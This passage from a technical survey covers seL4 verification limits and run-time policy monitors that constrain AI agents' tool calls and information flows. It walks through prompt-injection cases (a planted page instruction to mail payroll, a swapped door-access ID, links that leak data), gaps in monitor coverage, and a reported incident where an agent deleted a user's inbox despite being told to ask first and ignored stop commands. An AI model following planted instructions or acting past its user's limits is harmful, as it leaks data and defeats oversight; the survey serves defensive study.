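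seL4's correctness theorem covers each of these events. The programmer needs a theorem about the whole period from the call to its return, including a guarantee that the unrelated events did not change anything the program depends on. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Closing the Kernel-Userland Gap*, no published operating-system project had proved this for a call that waits on another program. Researchers who verified the seL4 Microkit, a library for building systems on the kernel, had to assume it. By July 2026 Sison's group had almost finished proofs for a few cases.

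### A receiver that gives itself away by reading

seL4's information flow theorem is also incomplete, because it leaves out fine-grained timing. Processors keep recently used data in caches, small and fast memories divided into units called lines. If one program pushes another's data out of a cache, the second program's next access takes longer. The second program can measure the delay and learn something about the first. This is a timing channel.

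The abstract model contains no cache, so two machines that differ only in what their caches hold are in the same state in the model. No proof about this model can fail because of a timing channel. *Time Protection* (2018) argued that operating systems should protect time as well as memory, and added such protection to seL4. The kernel gives each partition its own part of the large caches. When it switches partitions, it empties the small caches and starts the next partition only at a fixed time, so that the length of the switch reveals nothing.

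This design works for partitions that share no memory, but Sison shows that a one-way channel needs more. Suppose a sender, S, may pass data to a receiver, T, through a shared page of memory, and T may not signal S:

1. S writes to the shared page, which brings the page's lines into the cache. If S reads the page now, the read is fast.
2. The kernel switches to T. T's reads evict some of the page's lines from the cache.
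3. The kernel switches back to S, which reads the page again and measures how long each read takes. Slow reads show S that T has accessed the shared memory.

T can pass secrets to S by choosing whether to do this, and T can send more than one bit at a time because a page has many lines. T's writes also affect the timing, even if their only purpose is to wipe the data. Giving S and T separate parts of the cache does not help, because both have to use the lines that hold the shared page.

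To close this channel, the kernel must also empty the part of the large cache that holds the shared page when it switches from T to S. Sison's group tested a software method that loads other data to push the page out, but it still leaked. Verifying the method would also have required an exact model of how the cache decides which lines to evict, which would be hard to get from a manufacturer. The group now uses a RISC-V research processor that can empty chosen parts of its large cache on command.

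Adding time protection to a finished proof has been hard. The abstract model was originally meant to record every memory address the kernel touches. Sison (2026) reports in *Where are we with Time Protection?* that this record changed in more than 125 places where many existing proofs relied on nothing changing. After the group had repaired some of the resulting breakages, more than 685 remained. The group has since switched to a fixed set of addresses, with an invariant that references between kernel objects never point outside it. According to Sison, this removed the main cause of the breakages. The proof for the abstract model was still in progress in July 2026.

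### Bugs around the proved code

False assumptions about the environment caused many of the problems in early verified distributed systems. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) used code review and testing to examine three such systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs, including some that crashed servers.

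None of the 16 bugs was in the verified protocols, although Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for them there. They were in the specifications, in auxiliary tools, or in the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects a verified program to things like the network and the disk. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, explains that a specification can guarantee too little or too much. For example, it might leave open whether the system is allowed to carry out the same request twice.

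The study is nearly a decade old and covers only three research systems, so it cannot show how common such bugs are now. But seL4's verified configurations have a similar record, with defects only in the parts that the proof assumes are correct.

Verifiers can replace some of these assumptions with proofs. *Granite* (2026) describes a proof that a processor obeys a contract stating what its instructions do and what information they may leak. People who rely on the proof no longer have to trust the processor's circuit design, but they still have to trust the roughly 700-line contract, the definition of what an attacker can observe, and the models of memory and the outside world. If an attacker can observe something the definition leaves out, the proof does not rule out leaks through it.

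### The argument about a "specification gap"

*It's the Specification, Stupid!*, a 2025 opinion piece in *Communications of the ACM*, calls specification the Achilles' heel of formal verification. It argues that specifications are often vague, contradictory or wrong, and that they keep changing. It also argues that even a very precise specification only approximates the real computer and the physical world around it. It calls this second problem the specification gap and blames it for the alarming bugs that people still find in verified software.

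They also argue that verification usually comes too late, after designers have made the most serious mistakes, and that errors are at least as common in specifications as in implementations. The piece gives no figures, but seL4's are consistent with the second claim. The seL4 project made about 250 specification changes related to bugs in the algorithms or design, and found 160 bugs in the C code. The comparison is rough, since fixing one bug may take several changes.

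The paper proposes verifying specifications first and then generating the code from them. It also calls for shared "big specifications" of basic components such as processors, separation kernels and databases. It estimates that eight to ten of these, designed to fit together, would take 100 to 120 person-years, based on the authors' own experience with large verification projects.

Generating code would prevent mistakes like most of those in seL4's C code, but it would not correct the specification. A kernel generated from ARINC 653 would leak information through full queues just as a handwritten one does. Sharing a specification gives more people a chance to notice its faults, but the history of ARINC 653 suggests that sharing alone is not enough. The standard first appeared in 1996, and several manufacturers had built kernels that follow it before researchers found the faults by formalizing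 the text and trying to prove properties of it. This supports the call to analyse standards formally.

### Which faults a failed proof exposes

Experience with ARINC 653 and seL4 suggests that attempting a proof is a good way to find faults in a specification. But a fault makes the proof fail only if the specification conflicts with something else the verifiers have written down, so proof attempts expose some of the four faults much better than others.

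A wrong specification can be detected if someone has also stated a correct property that it violates. Zhao and colleagues found the leak through full queues because they described the services and also tried to prove noninterference. If an engineer reverses the direction of a channel in the communication policy, the error may not contradict any other statement, and the proof will then succeed.

Writing proofs exposes an omission in a specification only when one of the proofs needs the missing fact. The xv6 researchers discovered that their system call specifications were too weak when they tried to prove what "echo hello world" prints. The other proofs about seL4 do not need a timing property, so nobody would discover this way that it was missing.

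If two layers of a specification contradict each other, the refinement proof between them fails, as it did for ARINC 653. But if a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion can be proved from them. A verifier who accidentally assumes that a queue is both full and empty can prove that the kernel never leaks, or that it always does, and a proof checker will accept either proof. Vacuous theorems of any kind are easy to prove, so an unusually easy proof can be a warning sign.

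A proof assumes that its environment model is true and usually doesn't show whether it is, but a proof attempt can expose errors in the model when the model is very detailed. The xv6 researchers found a fault in the official RISC-V model because it stopped them from proving an invariant about page tables.

*After Cheap Discovery* (2026), an article about managing security flaws, warns that when a proof fails, an organization can weaken the specification until the proof succeeds instead of fixing its code. This is hard to detect because it looks like an engineering judgement, and the article recommends reviewing changes to a specification as carefully as changes to code. It also observes that if designers trust the wrong component and write that trust into the specification, the proof will not expose the mistake. Writing the specification at least forces them to state what they trust, and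 to do so earlier than they otherwise would.

### Running, testing, altering and reviewing

Engineers can also check a specification by running it. seL4's designers connected the Haskell prototype behind the executable specification to a hardware simulator, so they could run real user programs on it before the C version existed. Running it shows what the specified kernel does in the cases people try, but it cannot show the effects of anything the specification omits, such as a cache.

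A variant is to run the specification and the finished system on the same inputs and compare the results. *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026) describes this for an interpreter that applies rules about trust levels. The comparison exposed a defect within the first 188 random inputs, at a boundary between two subsystems where ordinary tests had missed it. The final version agreed with its specification on more than 70,000 inputs. The paper equates this with the evidence for seL4, but it is weaker evidence because seL4's proof covers every input. The method also cannot detect a mistake that the specification and the system share.

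Ordinary tests can expose such a mistake because a programmer writes down the expected result independently of the specification. They can also check the environment model. seL4's developers run hundreds of tests for every code change, with fairly dense testing of the parts that the proof assumes are correct, such as cache handling. But a test covers only the cases that someone thought of or a program generated. Leaks are especially hard to test for because noninterference compares two runs, and each may look normal on its own.

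Deliberate mutation means introducing a fault and checking whether the proof fails. For example, an engineer could delete the line of code that removes a received message from its buffer, then run the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, the specification does not require the kernel to remove the message. An engineer can check for a vacuous theorem in a similar way, by replacing its conclusion with something obviously false. If the proof tool can still prove the theorem, the assumptions are at fault. Mutation is good at finding requirements that are too weak, but it helps much less with a requirement that is strict and wrong, because the proof will reject every departure from it, including the correct behaviour. Mutation also cannot introduce a fault into something the model does not contain.

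Independent reviewers can ask whether a specification requires what people actually want, which no proof tool can determine. Alves-Foss and Taylor did this for the GWV policy and showed how an audit program could bypass its firewall. Zhao and colleagues reviewed their own model of ARINC 653 by hand and also proved 33 lemmas to check that its services matched the standard's text. These lemmas could not show that the text itself was wrong, and the leak through full queues appeared only in the security proof. Reviewers can also miss the same problems as the specification's writers. For example, a reviewer who doesn't know about timing channels is unlikely to ask why the specification leaves out the cache.

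## Writing an agent's permitted actions and information flows as rules

A separation kernel's communication policy is a fixed list of channels. Such a list is too coarse for an AI agent, which reads mail, files and web pages into one model and sends messages from it. If the only entry were "the agent may send mail", the agent could mail anything it had read. An agent policy must therefore depend on where a message's content came from, who may see it, and what the agent has already done.

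For example, an office agent might work for Dana, who manages a small firm. The agent can read mail, open files, fetch web pages and send mail. Dana asks it to look up a supplier's new prices and mail a summary to Omar, the firm's outside accountant. But someone has planted an instruction on the supplier's page to open the payroll file and mail it to a stranger, and the model follows it.

### One call from the model to the tool

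Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe a monitor called FORGE. It would handle the attempt to mail the payroll in five steps:

1. The model produces a request to call the tool send_mail, with the stranger's address and a text that contains the payroll.
2. Code that FORGE has inserted around the agent's tools suspends the call and passes it to the monitor.
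3. The monitor gathers facts about the tool and its arguments, the user the agent is working for, and the earlier messages and tool results that may have influenced the request. It waits until its record of these is up to date, since otherwise it might miss that the agent has just opened the payroll file.
4. The monitor applies the rules. If any rule forbids the call, the tool does not run and the model receives the reason. If a rule allows the call and none forbids it, the tool runs. If no rule applies, the deployer's default decides.
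5. When a tool runs, its result goes into the record, where it can affect decisions about later calls.

Someone has to prepare the material for these decisions before the agent starts:

| What someone writes | In the office example |
|---|---|
| Rules | Refuse mail to outsiders if untrusted text influenced it and it carries sensitive data |
| Tool contracts | send_mail sends its text to the address in its "to" field; fetch_page returns text that strangers may have written |
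| Data labels | The payroll file is sensitive; Omar's address is outside the firm |
| History conditions | The agent may delete a file only after Dana approves, and may mail Omar only once |

The rules and history conditions correspond to a kernel's communication policy, because they state what this firm permits. The tool contracts and labels belong to the environment model, because the monitor relies on them and usually cannot check whether they are true.

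### A rule about outside mail

FORGE's policies are in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from known ones. Each rule has its conclusion on the left and its conditions on the right, and a comma means "and". The rule about outside mail could look like this:

```
Deny(a) :- SendsOutside(a), Untrusted(a), Sensitive(a).

Untrusted(e) :- WebText(e).
Untrusted(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Untrusted(d).

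Sensitive(e) :- PayrollData(e).
Sensitive(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Sensitive(d).
```

The first line blocks a call that sends something outside the firm if the call is both untrusted and sensitive. The other lines define "untrusted" and "sensitive". Text from the web is untrusted, the payroll data is sensitive, and each label also applies to anything that depends on something with that label.

Let p be the supplier's page, q the contents of the payroll file and m the mail to the stranger. The monitor starts with five facts:

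WebText(p), PayrollData(q), SendsOutside(m), DependsOn(m, p), DependsOn(m, q)

From WebText(p) the monitor derives Untrusted(p), and because m depends on p, it derives Untrusted(m). It derives Sensitive(m) from the payroll data in the same way. All three conditions for Deny(m) hold, so the mail does not go out. If the agent had copied the payroll into a draft and mailed that, the monitor would have reached the same result in one more step. The rules are recursive, so they work for chains of any length.

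The monitor cannot determine which parts of its input a model used, so FORGE records that every output depends on every message the model received. Once the agent has read both the web page and the payroll, the rule blocks all its outside email, even a note that the office is closed on Friday. Palumbo and colleagues accept these extra dependencies because they can only cause unnecessary refusals, whereas a missing dependency could hide a leak.

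The rule also permits some actions that Dana might not expect. If the agent mails the payroll to Omar by mistake, without having read any untrusted text, the condition Untrusted(a) is false and the mail goes out. Dropping that condition would prevent the mistake but also stop the agent from sending payroll data to a tax adviser when Dana asks it to, so the right version depends on the firm.

Missing labels are more dangerous, because Datalog treats any fact it cannot derive as false. If a colleague saves a copy of the payroll as "March.xlsx" and nobody labels it, the monitor treats the file as harmless. Palumbo and colleagues guarantee only that the monitor enforces the policy it receives, so it will allow any unsafe action the policy permits.

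### Labels that narrow as the agent reads

"Sensitive" does not specify who may see the data. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, use labels with two parts, a set R of permitted readers and a level of trust t. When an agent combines two sources, the monitor keeps only the readers that both sources permit and takes the lower trust level:

(R₁, t₁) ∧ (R₂, t₂) = (R₁ ∩ R₂, min(t₁, t₂))

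Suppose Dana and her colleague Ben may read the payroll, and that it is trusted. Dana, Ben and Omar may all read the supplier's page, but its trust level is "suspicious". An agent that has read both has the label

({Dana, Ben}, trusted) ∧ ({Dana, Ben, Omar}, suspicious) = ({Dana, Ben}, suspicious)

The agent may now mail Ben but not Omar. If it also opens an invoice that only Dana and Omar may read, the label becomes ({Dana}, suspicious), and the agent may no longer mail Ben either. The order in which it reads the sources doesn't affect the final label.

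Such labels can prevent leaks even when there is no attacker. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of a user, Alex, whose agent answers his mail. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who is not yet allowed to know the figures, has asked about them. Once the agent has read both emails, its output may go only to the people allowed to read both, {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it may not answer Marco by itself. It could if Priya had copied Marco into her email. Nobody has to label these emails by hand, since their addresses show who may read them. Files and web pages may have no equally reliable source of labels.

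APPA also needs a contract for each tool, which declares how the tool's result will change the agent's label, what must hold before the tool may run, and which effects to record if it succeeds. The declared label matters because some tools read and send in one call. For example, a tool called mail_file might open a file and mail it. Before the call, the agent's label is ({Dana, Ben, Omar}, trusted), so a monitor that checked only this label would let the tool mail the payroll to Omar. APPA combines the agent's label with the one in the contract, gets ({Dana, Ben}, trusted), and refuses the call before the tool opens the file. When a tool does run, APPA checks the actual result before the model receives it, in case it differs from the contract.

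Ordinary reading can only narrow a label. An agent that reads one suspicious page would therefore remain suspicious for the rest of its task, and might be unable to finish it. APPA offers several ways out:

- *A separate branch.* A temporary copy of the agent reads the web page and returns only a few values in a fixed form, such as a price and a currency. The page can still make it return a false price, so the deployer must decide whether to trust the values.
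- *Approval for one call.* Dana, or a rule she has set up, approves a particular mail to a particular address. The approval does not extend to any other call.
- *A trusted transformation.* A program removes the salaries from a document, and the result gets a less restrictive label.

The last two are forms of declassification, the deliberate release of information that would otherwise have to stay confined. The office agent's deployer has to define the permitted transformations and approvals in the policy.

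Deployers can postpone some of this work. Results from a tool without a contract get the label "unknown", and the agent can use them until a check depends on the missing information. The check then fails unless the deployer has registered a way to determine the label.

### Permissions that run out

Suppose Dana asks the agent to delete two old drafts, A and B, once each. The monitor must record which permissions the agent has used, or it will treat a second request to delete A the same as the first. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) shows that such permissions can have unexpected effects even when the monitor keeps this record.

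Their monitor searches a list of permissions in order and uses the first one that fits and is not yet used up. The original list allows one deletion of B, then one deletion of A. Now suppose someone tries to make the policy more generous by letting the first permission cover either file:

| Calls | Original: B once, then A once | Revised: A or B once, then A once |
|---|---|---|
| Delete A, then B | allows both | allows A, refuses B |
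| Delete B, then A | allows both | allows both |
| Delete A, then A again | refuses the second | allows both |

Under the revised list, deleting A uses up the first permission and leaves none for B. The wider permission prevents a legitimate task and also lets the agent delete A twice.

A more sophisticated monitor cannot always avoid this problem. Suppose one permission allows the agent to delete A or B, another allows it to delete A or C, and its first request is to delete A. Using up the first permission prevents the agent from deleting B afterwards, while using up the second prevents it from deleting C. The monitor has to choose before the next request arrives, so the order of the permissions becomes part of what the policy means.

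Agenra can check whether a revised policy preserves every task that worked before. Its checker tries to match each use of an old permission with a use of a new one, at every stage. Raising a limit passes this check because the old tasks still work. But raising the limit on mail from one to two also allows a second mail, so the author has to check separately that the new policy is safe.

The author must also decide what counts as a use of a permission. Agenra counts a call before the tool runs, so an email that fails to go out still uses up the permission. APPA records an effect only when the tool reports success, so if an email goes out but the tool reports an error, a rule that allows only one email may allow another.

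InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes the same problem in money transfers. A policy limits total transfers to $5,000, and an agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same time. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is still zero when each request arrives, and all three go through. Changing one word makes the rule add up requests instead, and the monitor then refuses the third because it would bring the total to $6,000.

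Limits and labels together may still not describe a task fully, and an incomplete policy can look reasonable until someone thinks of an email that it wrongly allows. In Agenra's main example, an agent must send the public fields of a private report to Alice once, at the address in a company directory. The policy takes about twenty declarations. An earlier version required the text to be public but did not require it to come from the report, so the agent could send Alice any public text. A further rule requires the text to come from the program that extracts public fields. But the agent could run that program on text from an attacker, and preventing this takes another rule.

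### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL and FIDES keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the tools. In CaMeL, one model plans the sequence of tool calls from the user's request alone, and a second model only processes text. An instruction planted on a supplier's page cannot add a call to open the payroll, because the plan is complete before either model reads the page.

The attacker may still be able to change the arguments of a planned call. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with an agent that controls a front door. The owner asked it to give access to a daughter whose ID was in a recent message, and an attacker's message supplied a different ID. The agent followed its plan and let the wrong person in. The office agent would have the same problem if Dana asked it to use "the address in Omar's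 latest email". CaMeL can also attach permissions to individual values and check them when a tool runs, but someone has to write policies for those values.

FIDES labels data for confidentiality and trust. It can store untrusted text in variables that the planning model does not see, and a separate model answers questions about that text. Microsoft has added the approach to its Agent Framework and, as an experimental option, to GitHub Copilot's command-line agent. For each tool on a new server, Microsoft's labelling gateway needs a description of the output's structure, a function that computes the output's labels, and a policy. An office agent with ten tools would need thirty such items, though some of the policies can come from a built-in set.

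One of Microsoft's sample policies covers a tool that posts messages to a team channel. The policy allows the call if no untrusted data has influenced the agent. Otherwise it looks up the channel's members and allows the call if all of them are permitted to read the message. If any are not, it asks the user. This stops a planted instruction from revealing secrets, but an agent that has read only trusted data can still post secrets to the wrong channel by mistake.

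### Fewer labels, or none for the tools

SEAgent, proposed by Ji and colleagues, is meant to reduce the work of writing rules by using broad categories. The deployer gives each tool five attributes, including whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, and whether its results are personal. The monitor records the flow of information as a graph, and a policy describes a path through that graph. One policy forbids any path to the email tool from a tool that returns highly sensitive personal data. It would stop the office agent from mailing the payroll to the stranger, but it would also stop the agent from mailing it to Dana, unless someone adds a condition on the address.

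If no policy matches a call, SEAgent allows it. A forgotten rule can therefore let a harmful action through, whereas in a system that refuses by default it would usually block a harmless one. SEAgent can also prompt the user about a call, and the user can choose to allow the same pattern permanently. This adds a high-priority rule, so someone who only wants to finish a task can change the policy with a click.

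Tool contracts are hardest to write for a command line, because a single command may run a script that does almost anything. Tether (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) determines what a command does by running it on a temporary layer over the file system, tracing its requests to the operating system and holding back its network traffic. It translates what it observes into eleven kinds of action, such as reading, copying and uploading, and checks these actions against the policy. If the policy permits them all, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the traffic. Otherwise it discards both.

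Suppose the office agent has a command line and uploads a public file, summary.txt, which Tether allows. The agent then copies the payroll over summary.txt, and Tether marks the file as sensitive. When the agent repeats the same upload command, Tether refuses it. Nobody needed to write contracts for the copy and upload commands, but someone had to label the payroll and list where the agent may upload files. The policy Sistla and colleagues used for their tests has 24 rules, plus lists of exceptions.

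System calls show which files a program opened but not what it did with their contents. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats information as having flowed from the first to the second. A text search across every folder also opens the payroll file, so Tether treats the agent as having read it and may block later actions. Tether does not yet model background processes or database queries, so a cautious deployer has to forbid them.

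### Cedar and Dogwood in commercial use

Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses its own policy language, Cedar, in AgentCore, a commercial service for running agents. According to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, a gateway between the agent and its tools refuses every call that no rule permits. A rule for the office agent might be:

```
permit (
  principal,
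  action == AgentCore::Action::"send_mail",
  resource
)
when { context.input.to == "omar@accounts.example" };
```

This rule stops the mail to the stranger without any labels or history, but it does not protect the payroll. If the planted instruction told the agent to include the payroll in its summary for Omar, the rule would permit the mail, because it depends only on the address.

Cedar's simplicity makes its policies easy to analyse. AWS automatically generates a description of the available tools and their arguments, and checks that each rule refers only to those. Another program translates the rules into logical formulas and looks for mistakes, such as a rule that can never apply because it requires a customer to be both "Gold" and "Platinum". It can also compare two versions of a policy and report which actions the new one permits more freely. A rule with a plausible but wrong address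 for Omar would still pass these checks.

Standard Cedar gives the same answer to the same request, whatever happened before. In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, which extends Cedar with conditions on earlier events, and AgentCore supports it. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, AgentCore records the events of each session and evaluates the conditions at every request. A policy author can now forbid an agent from sending outside mail after it has opened the payroll, or limit how many emails it sends. Deployers can test a policy in a mode that logs its decisions without enforcing them.

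Conditions on earlier events give Dogwood extra power, but InfoQ reports that Cedar's automated analysis does not work for them, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. Dogwood also keeps no labels on files, as Sistla and colleagues point out, so a rule author who wants to follow the payroll through a series of copies has to write out each step and can cover only a fixed number of them. The simpler rule, which forbids all outside mail once the agent has opened the payroll, also blocks the harmless price summary.

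AWS has begun to apply these languages below the level of tool calls. Its *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* describes a system that runs scripts and uses Cedar rules to authorize every operation on the host computer. In October 2026 AWS introduced Strands Box, which applies Dogwood to its built-in shell, Python and network functions.

The table compares what the designs add and what they ask of the deployer.

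| Design | What it can express or prevent | What the deployer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Untrusted text cannot change the plan | Policies for values, if arguments need protection |
| FIDES | Only permitted readers receive data; untrusted text stays hidden from the planner | Labels and a policy for each tool |
| FORGE | Rules about chains of influence and approvals | Datalog rules and the facts they use |
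| APPA | Reader sets, trust levels, earlier effects and exceptions for single calls | Tool contracts, approvals and transformations |
| Agenra | Usage limits, the origin of each argument and addresses found during the task | Tool effects, labels and a contract for each task |
| SEAgent | Forbidden paths between categories of tools, agents and databases | A few attributes for each of them, and path rules |
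| Tether | Flows through files and arbitrary commands that it can trace | Initial labels, permitted hosts and rules |
| Cedar | Conditions on one request and its user | Rules about tools and arguments |
| Dogwood | Cedar's conditions, plus earlier events, counts and totals | Cedar's rules, conditions on history and a reliable record of events |

### What checking at run time saves

A kernel proof has to cover every sequence of operations the kernel could perform, while a monitor only has to decide whether to allow the next call in the current run. It can refuse an action by the office agent even if nobody expected that action. This does not require proving how the language model behaves, which would be infeasible with present methods, or even describing how it chooses its actions.

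This also removes the need for most of the auxiliary annotations that the verifiers of PikeOS and seL4 had to write. The office agent's deployer doesn't have to write contracts for the AI model's internal steps or invariants about its memory. A monitor does need an abstract model, but it can be small. In Tether, this model consists of the agent's current label, its privilege level, and the labels of files and other resources.

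However, a monitor observes only one run, so it cannot establish noninterference, which compares different runs. Sistla and colleagues acknowledge this and add that Tether cannot guarantee that a task will eventually finish.

Mistakes in an agent's policy also tend to be found later than mistakes in a kernel's. A kernel's verifiers may discover that a rule is too permissive when a proof fails. With a monitor, a rule that is too strict is soon noticed because Dana's mail does not go out, but a rule that is too permissive produces no error message, and the leaked mail looks like any other mail.

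The monitor still depends on accurate tool contracts. If the contract for a "share" button omits that it also emails the file to outsiders, the monitor may let the agent send them the payroll even though every rule is correct. Shivakumar and colleagues tested a similar mistake with a tool that deleted more files than its declaration listed, and the monitor allowed the undeclared deletion.

Choosing labels can be just as difficult, because it may require a judgement about the world. In one of Ji and colleagues' tests, SEAgent stopped an agent from recording health data after it had consulted Wikipedia. They suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted to avoid such refusals. But strangers can edit Wikipedia, so that label would also let an instruction planted there reach sensitive tools.

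Finally, every route to the outside world must pass through the monitor, a condition known as complete mediation. Some routes are easy to overlook. If the agent's answer to Dana contains a link to an image, her computer may fetch the image automatically, and an attacker can hide payroll figures in the link's address. Microsoft therefore suggests treating links to unapproved sites as public channels. AgentCore's rules apply only to calls that go through its gateway, so they do not cover a tool that the agent can reach another way.

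### Does the monitor need a proof too?

The monitor should also be verified, because a mistake in its code may let an attacker get past a perfect policy. Verifying the monitor is much easier than verifying the agent, and two of these projects have already proved important parts of their monitors in the Lean proof checker.

Agenra checks each call with a compiled program whose functions Shivakumar and colleagues verified in Lean. They proved, for example, that an argument has the origin a rule requires and that finite usage limits hold. Their proofs assume that the monitor handles one call at a time, and they don't cover some of the software, including the Python code that translates policies and passes calls to the verified core.

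Sistla and colleagues proved several general properties of Tether's policy language. Adding a permissive rule cannot cancel another rule's refusal, the order of the rules makes no difference, and a refused action leaves the recorded labels unchanged. A supplier can prove such properties once for all customers.

They also proved seven properties of their own 24-rule policy. One is that data labelled "Secret" never enters the agent's context, however many permitted actions the agent performs. To check a property like this, the policy's author describes a bad state in a few lines, and a language model looks for either a proof that the agent can never reach it or a sequence of actions that leads there. Such a proof covers all possible behaviours, but only for eleven simple kinds of action, and it doesn't cover the agent's language model. The description of the bad state also gives the author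 a second statement to compare with the rules, which can expose some rules that are too permissive.

These proofs assume that the list of actions is correct. If Tether does not detect that a command has read the payroll, the verified part will correctly judge the wrong action. Sistla and colleagues therefore generated chains of file operations, carried them out with randomly chosen commands, and compared Tether's verdicts with the right ones. They also asked an AI agent to get around the monitor. These tests exposed gaps in the tracing, including one involving hard links, which give the same file a second name. Proofs about the policy language could not have revealed that gap, because the code that traces commands is outside the verified part.

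## Permissions that depend on purpose and meaning

A separation kernel's communication policy doesn't have to specify why a partition sends a message or what the message means, but an office agent's user cares about both. If Dana asks the agent to email her colleague Ben a summary of a file, the agent may use the same tool, address and file to send either the summary she wanted or one that reveals something Ben was not supposed to learn.

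### A summary for someone who knows part of the story

Suppose Dana's firm will move to a smaller office in June and lay off two of its five employees. Both plans are in one confidential file. Ben is organizing the move but doesn't know about the layoffs. Dana asks the agent to send him a summary of what he needs for the move.

The agent leaves out the job losses but mentions that the new office needs three desks. Ben knows that all five employees use a desk, so he can deduce the job losses. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) lists this as one of three typical ways agents leak private information. The other two are sending the secret itself or more detail than the task requires, and sharing information with too wide an audience, for instance through a calendar entry. Leaks by deduction are particularly hard to detect with a filter on outgoing text, because the text may contain nothing secret.

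Let f be the secret, m the message, and K everything Ben already knows. A rule that protects the secret would have to require that

f does not follow from K and m together

A monitor can observe m, Ben's address and the files the agent has read. It can identify f if Dana has marked the passage about job losses. But K includes things Ben heard in the corridor, which no monitor can observe. Labelling the whole file removes the need to observe K, but gives a bad result either way. The monitor lets Ben have everything in the file if he is a permitted reader, and no summary at all if he isn't.

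### "Clean up my inbox"

Dana also asks the agent to clean up her inbox. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) point out in *Contextual Agent Security* that whether an agent should delete an email depends on the email's content, whether the account is for work or private use, and the goal, such as erasing sensitive messages or just clearing out trash.

A rule for this task would have to state whether "clean up" includes deleting or only archiving, which emails Dana considers worthless, and whether she will need any of them later. A monitor can observe an email's sender, date and folder, and whether Dana has opened it, but not what the email is worth to her. An old price quote looks worthless until the supplier disputes the price, and Dana may not know she wants to keep it until she sees it again.

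In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, lost an inbox this way. According to Goldman (2026) in *Fortune*, Yue's OpenClaw agent deleted everything, although she had told it to ask first. The agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox. In a post that Willison reproduced on his weblog, Yue explains that the real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation, and lost her instruction when it did. It kept going while she repeatedly told it to stop.

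A monitor could have prevented this, because it could have observed whether Yue had approved a deletion. A rule stored outside the model's input would have survived the condensing and blocked every deletion until she approved it, but she would still have had to decide which deletions to approve.

### A web page with instructions to follow

Finally, Dana asks the agent to register the firm with a new supplier by following the instructions on the supplier's website. The page tells visitors to open an account, upload a company certificate and email their bank details for checking. CaMeL's defence is to complete the plan before any model reads the page, but here the agent needs the page to make the plan.

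A rule would need to identify the page Dana meant, establish that nobody has tampered with it, and separate the registration instructions from any others. A monitor can check the page's address and record that a request depends on its text, but it cannot observe whether this supplier really asks new customers for bank details by email.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, give a similar example in which the sender of an email requests a travel refund and claims that the department head has approved it. The email is dangerous only if the claim is false. A defence that makes the agent ignore all such claims also makes it ignore genuine approvals.

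They tested this with 4,200 pairs of work emails. The emails in each pair differed in one clause, which in one version claimed that someone had already authorized the assistant to reply. Two programs for detecting prompt injection could barely distinguish the versions, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. This is unsurprising, since the programs were given only the email, and whether the agent should reply depends on what the user asked for. But the models that were given the user's request also did badly. When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama-3.3-70B still sent a reply about half the time, and a version trained to resist prompt injection replied more than 85 percent of the time. Both models are old, so these rates are a poor guide to current agents.

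Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also argue informally that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without blocking some legitimate actions. An attacker can always make a false claim that would justify the action if it were true. If the monitor cannot check the claim, it cannot distinguish the honest case from the fraudulent one, so it has to allow both or block both. The argument fails where the monitor can check the claim, for example against a firm's database of approvals that outsiders cannot change. But somebody has to build such a record for every kind of claim, and none exists for what Dana meant by "clean up".

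### Contextual integrity

The best-known theory of when information may flow comes from the philosophy of privacy. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) argued that protecting privacy means respecting the norms of the context in which people share information. For example, a user may tell an assistant about an illness to get health advice. If the assistant later mentions the illness in an email to the user's colleague, it violates the norms under which the user shared it. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) calls this contextual migration. A check on access alone would not detect the violation, because the assistant was allowed to have the information.

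The theory describes a flow of information by its sender, recipient, subject (the person the information is about), information type, and transmission principle (the terms on which it flows, such as "with consent"). Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend this to actions. The sender becomes whoever originated a request, and the transmission principle becomes whatever the user has authorized. The table applies the five parameters to two of Dana's requests.

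| Parameter | Summary for Ben | Registration with the supplier | What a monitor can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Dana, through her agent | Dana, or whoever wrote the page | The account or web address, but not who really wrote the text |
| Recipient | Ben | The supplier | The address |
| Subject | The two employees | The firm | Only what someone has labelled |
| Type of information | Plans for the move, and by implication the job losses | Certificate and bank details | Words and labels, but not what they imply |
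| Terms | Only what Ben needs for the move | Only what registration requires | Dana's wording, but not how far she meant it to reach |

The theory gives a policy author five parameters to specify for each norm, but specifying them for every norm that matters is much harder than listing them. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) explains that people may not have written their norms down as explicit rules, and that the terms on which information flows are potentially innumerable. Information can flow with notice, with authorization, or in return for other information, for example.

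Computer scientists have tried to get the norms from elsewhere. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) describes how Barth and colleagues took them from legislation and wrote them in temporal logic, which can express the order of events. Their framework needs the norms as an input, and no legislation covers what Ben may know about the office move. Later researchers asked people to judge short scenarios, but what a population finds appropriate may differ from what Dana's firm expects.

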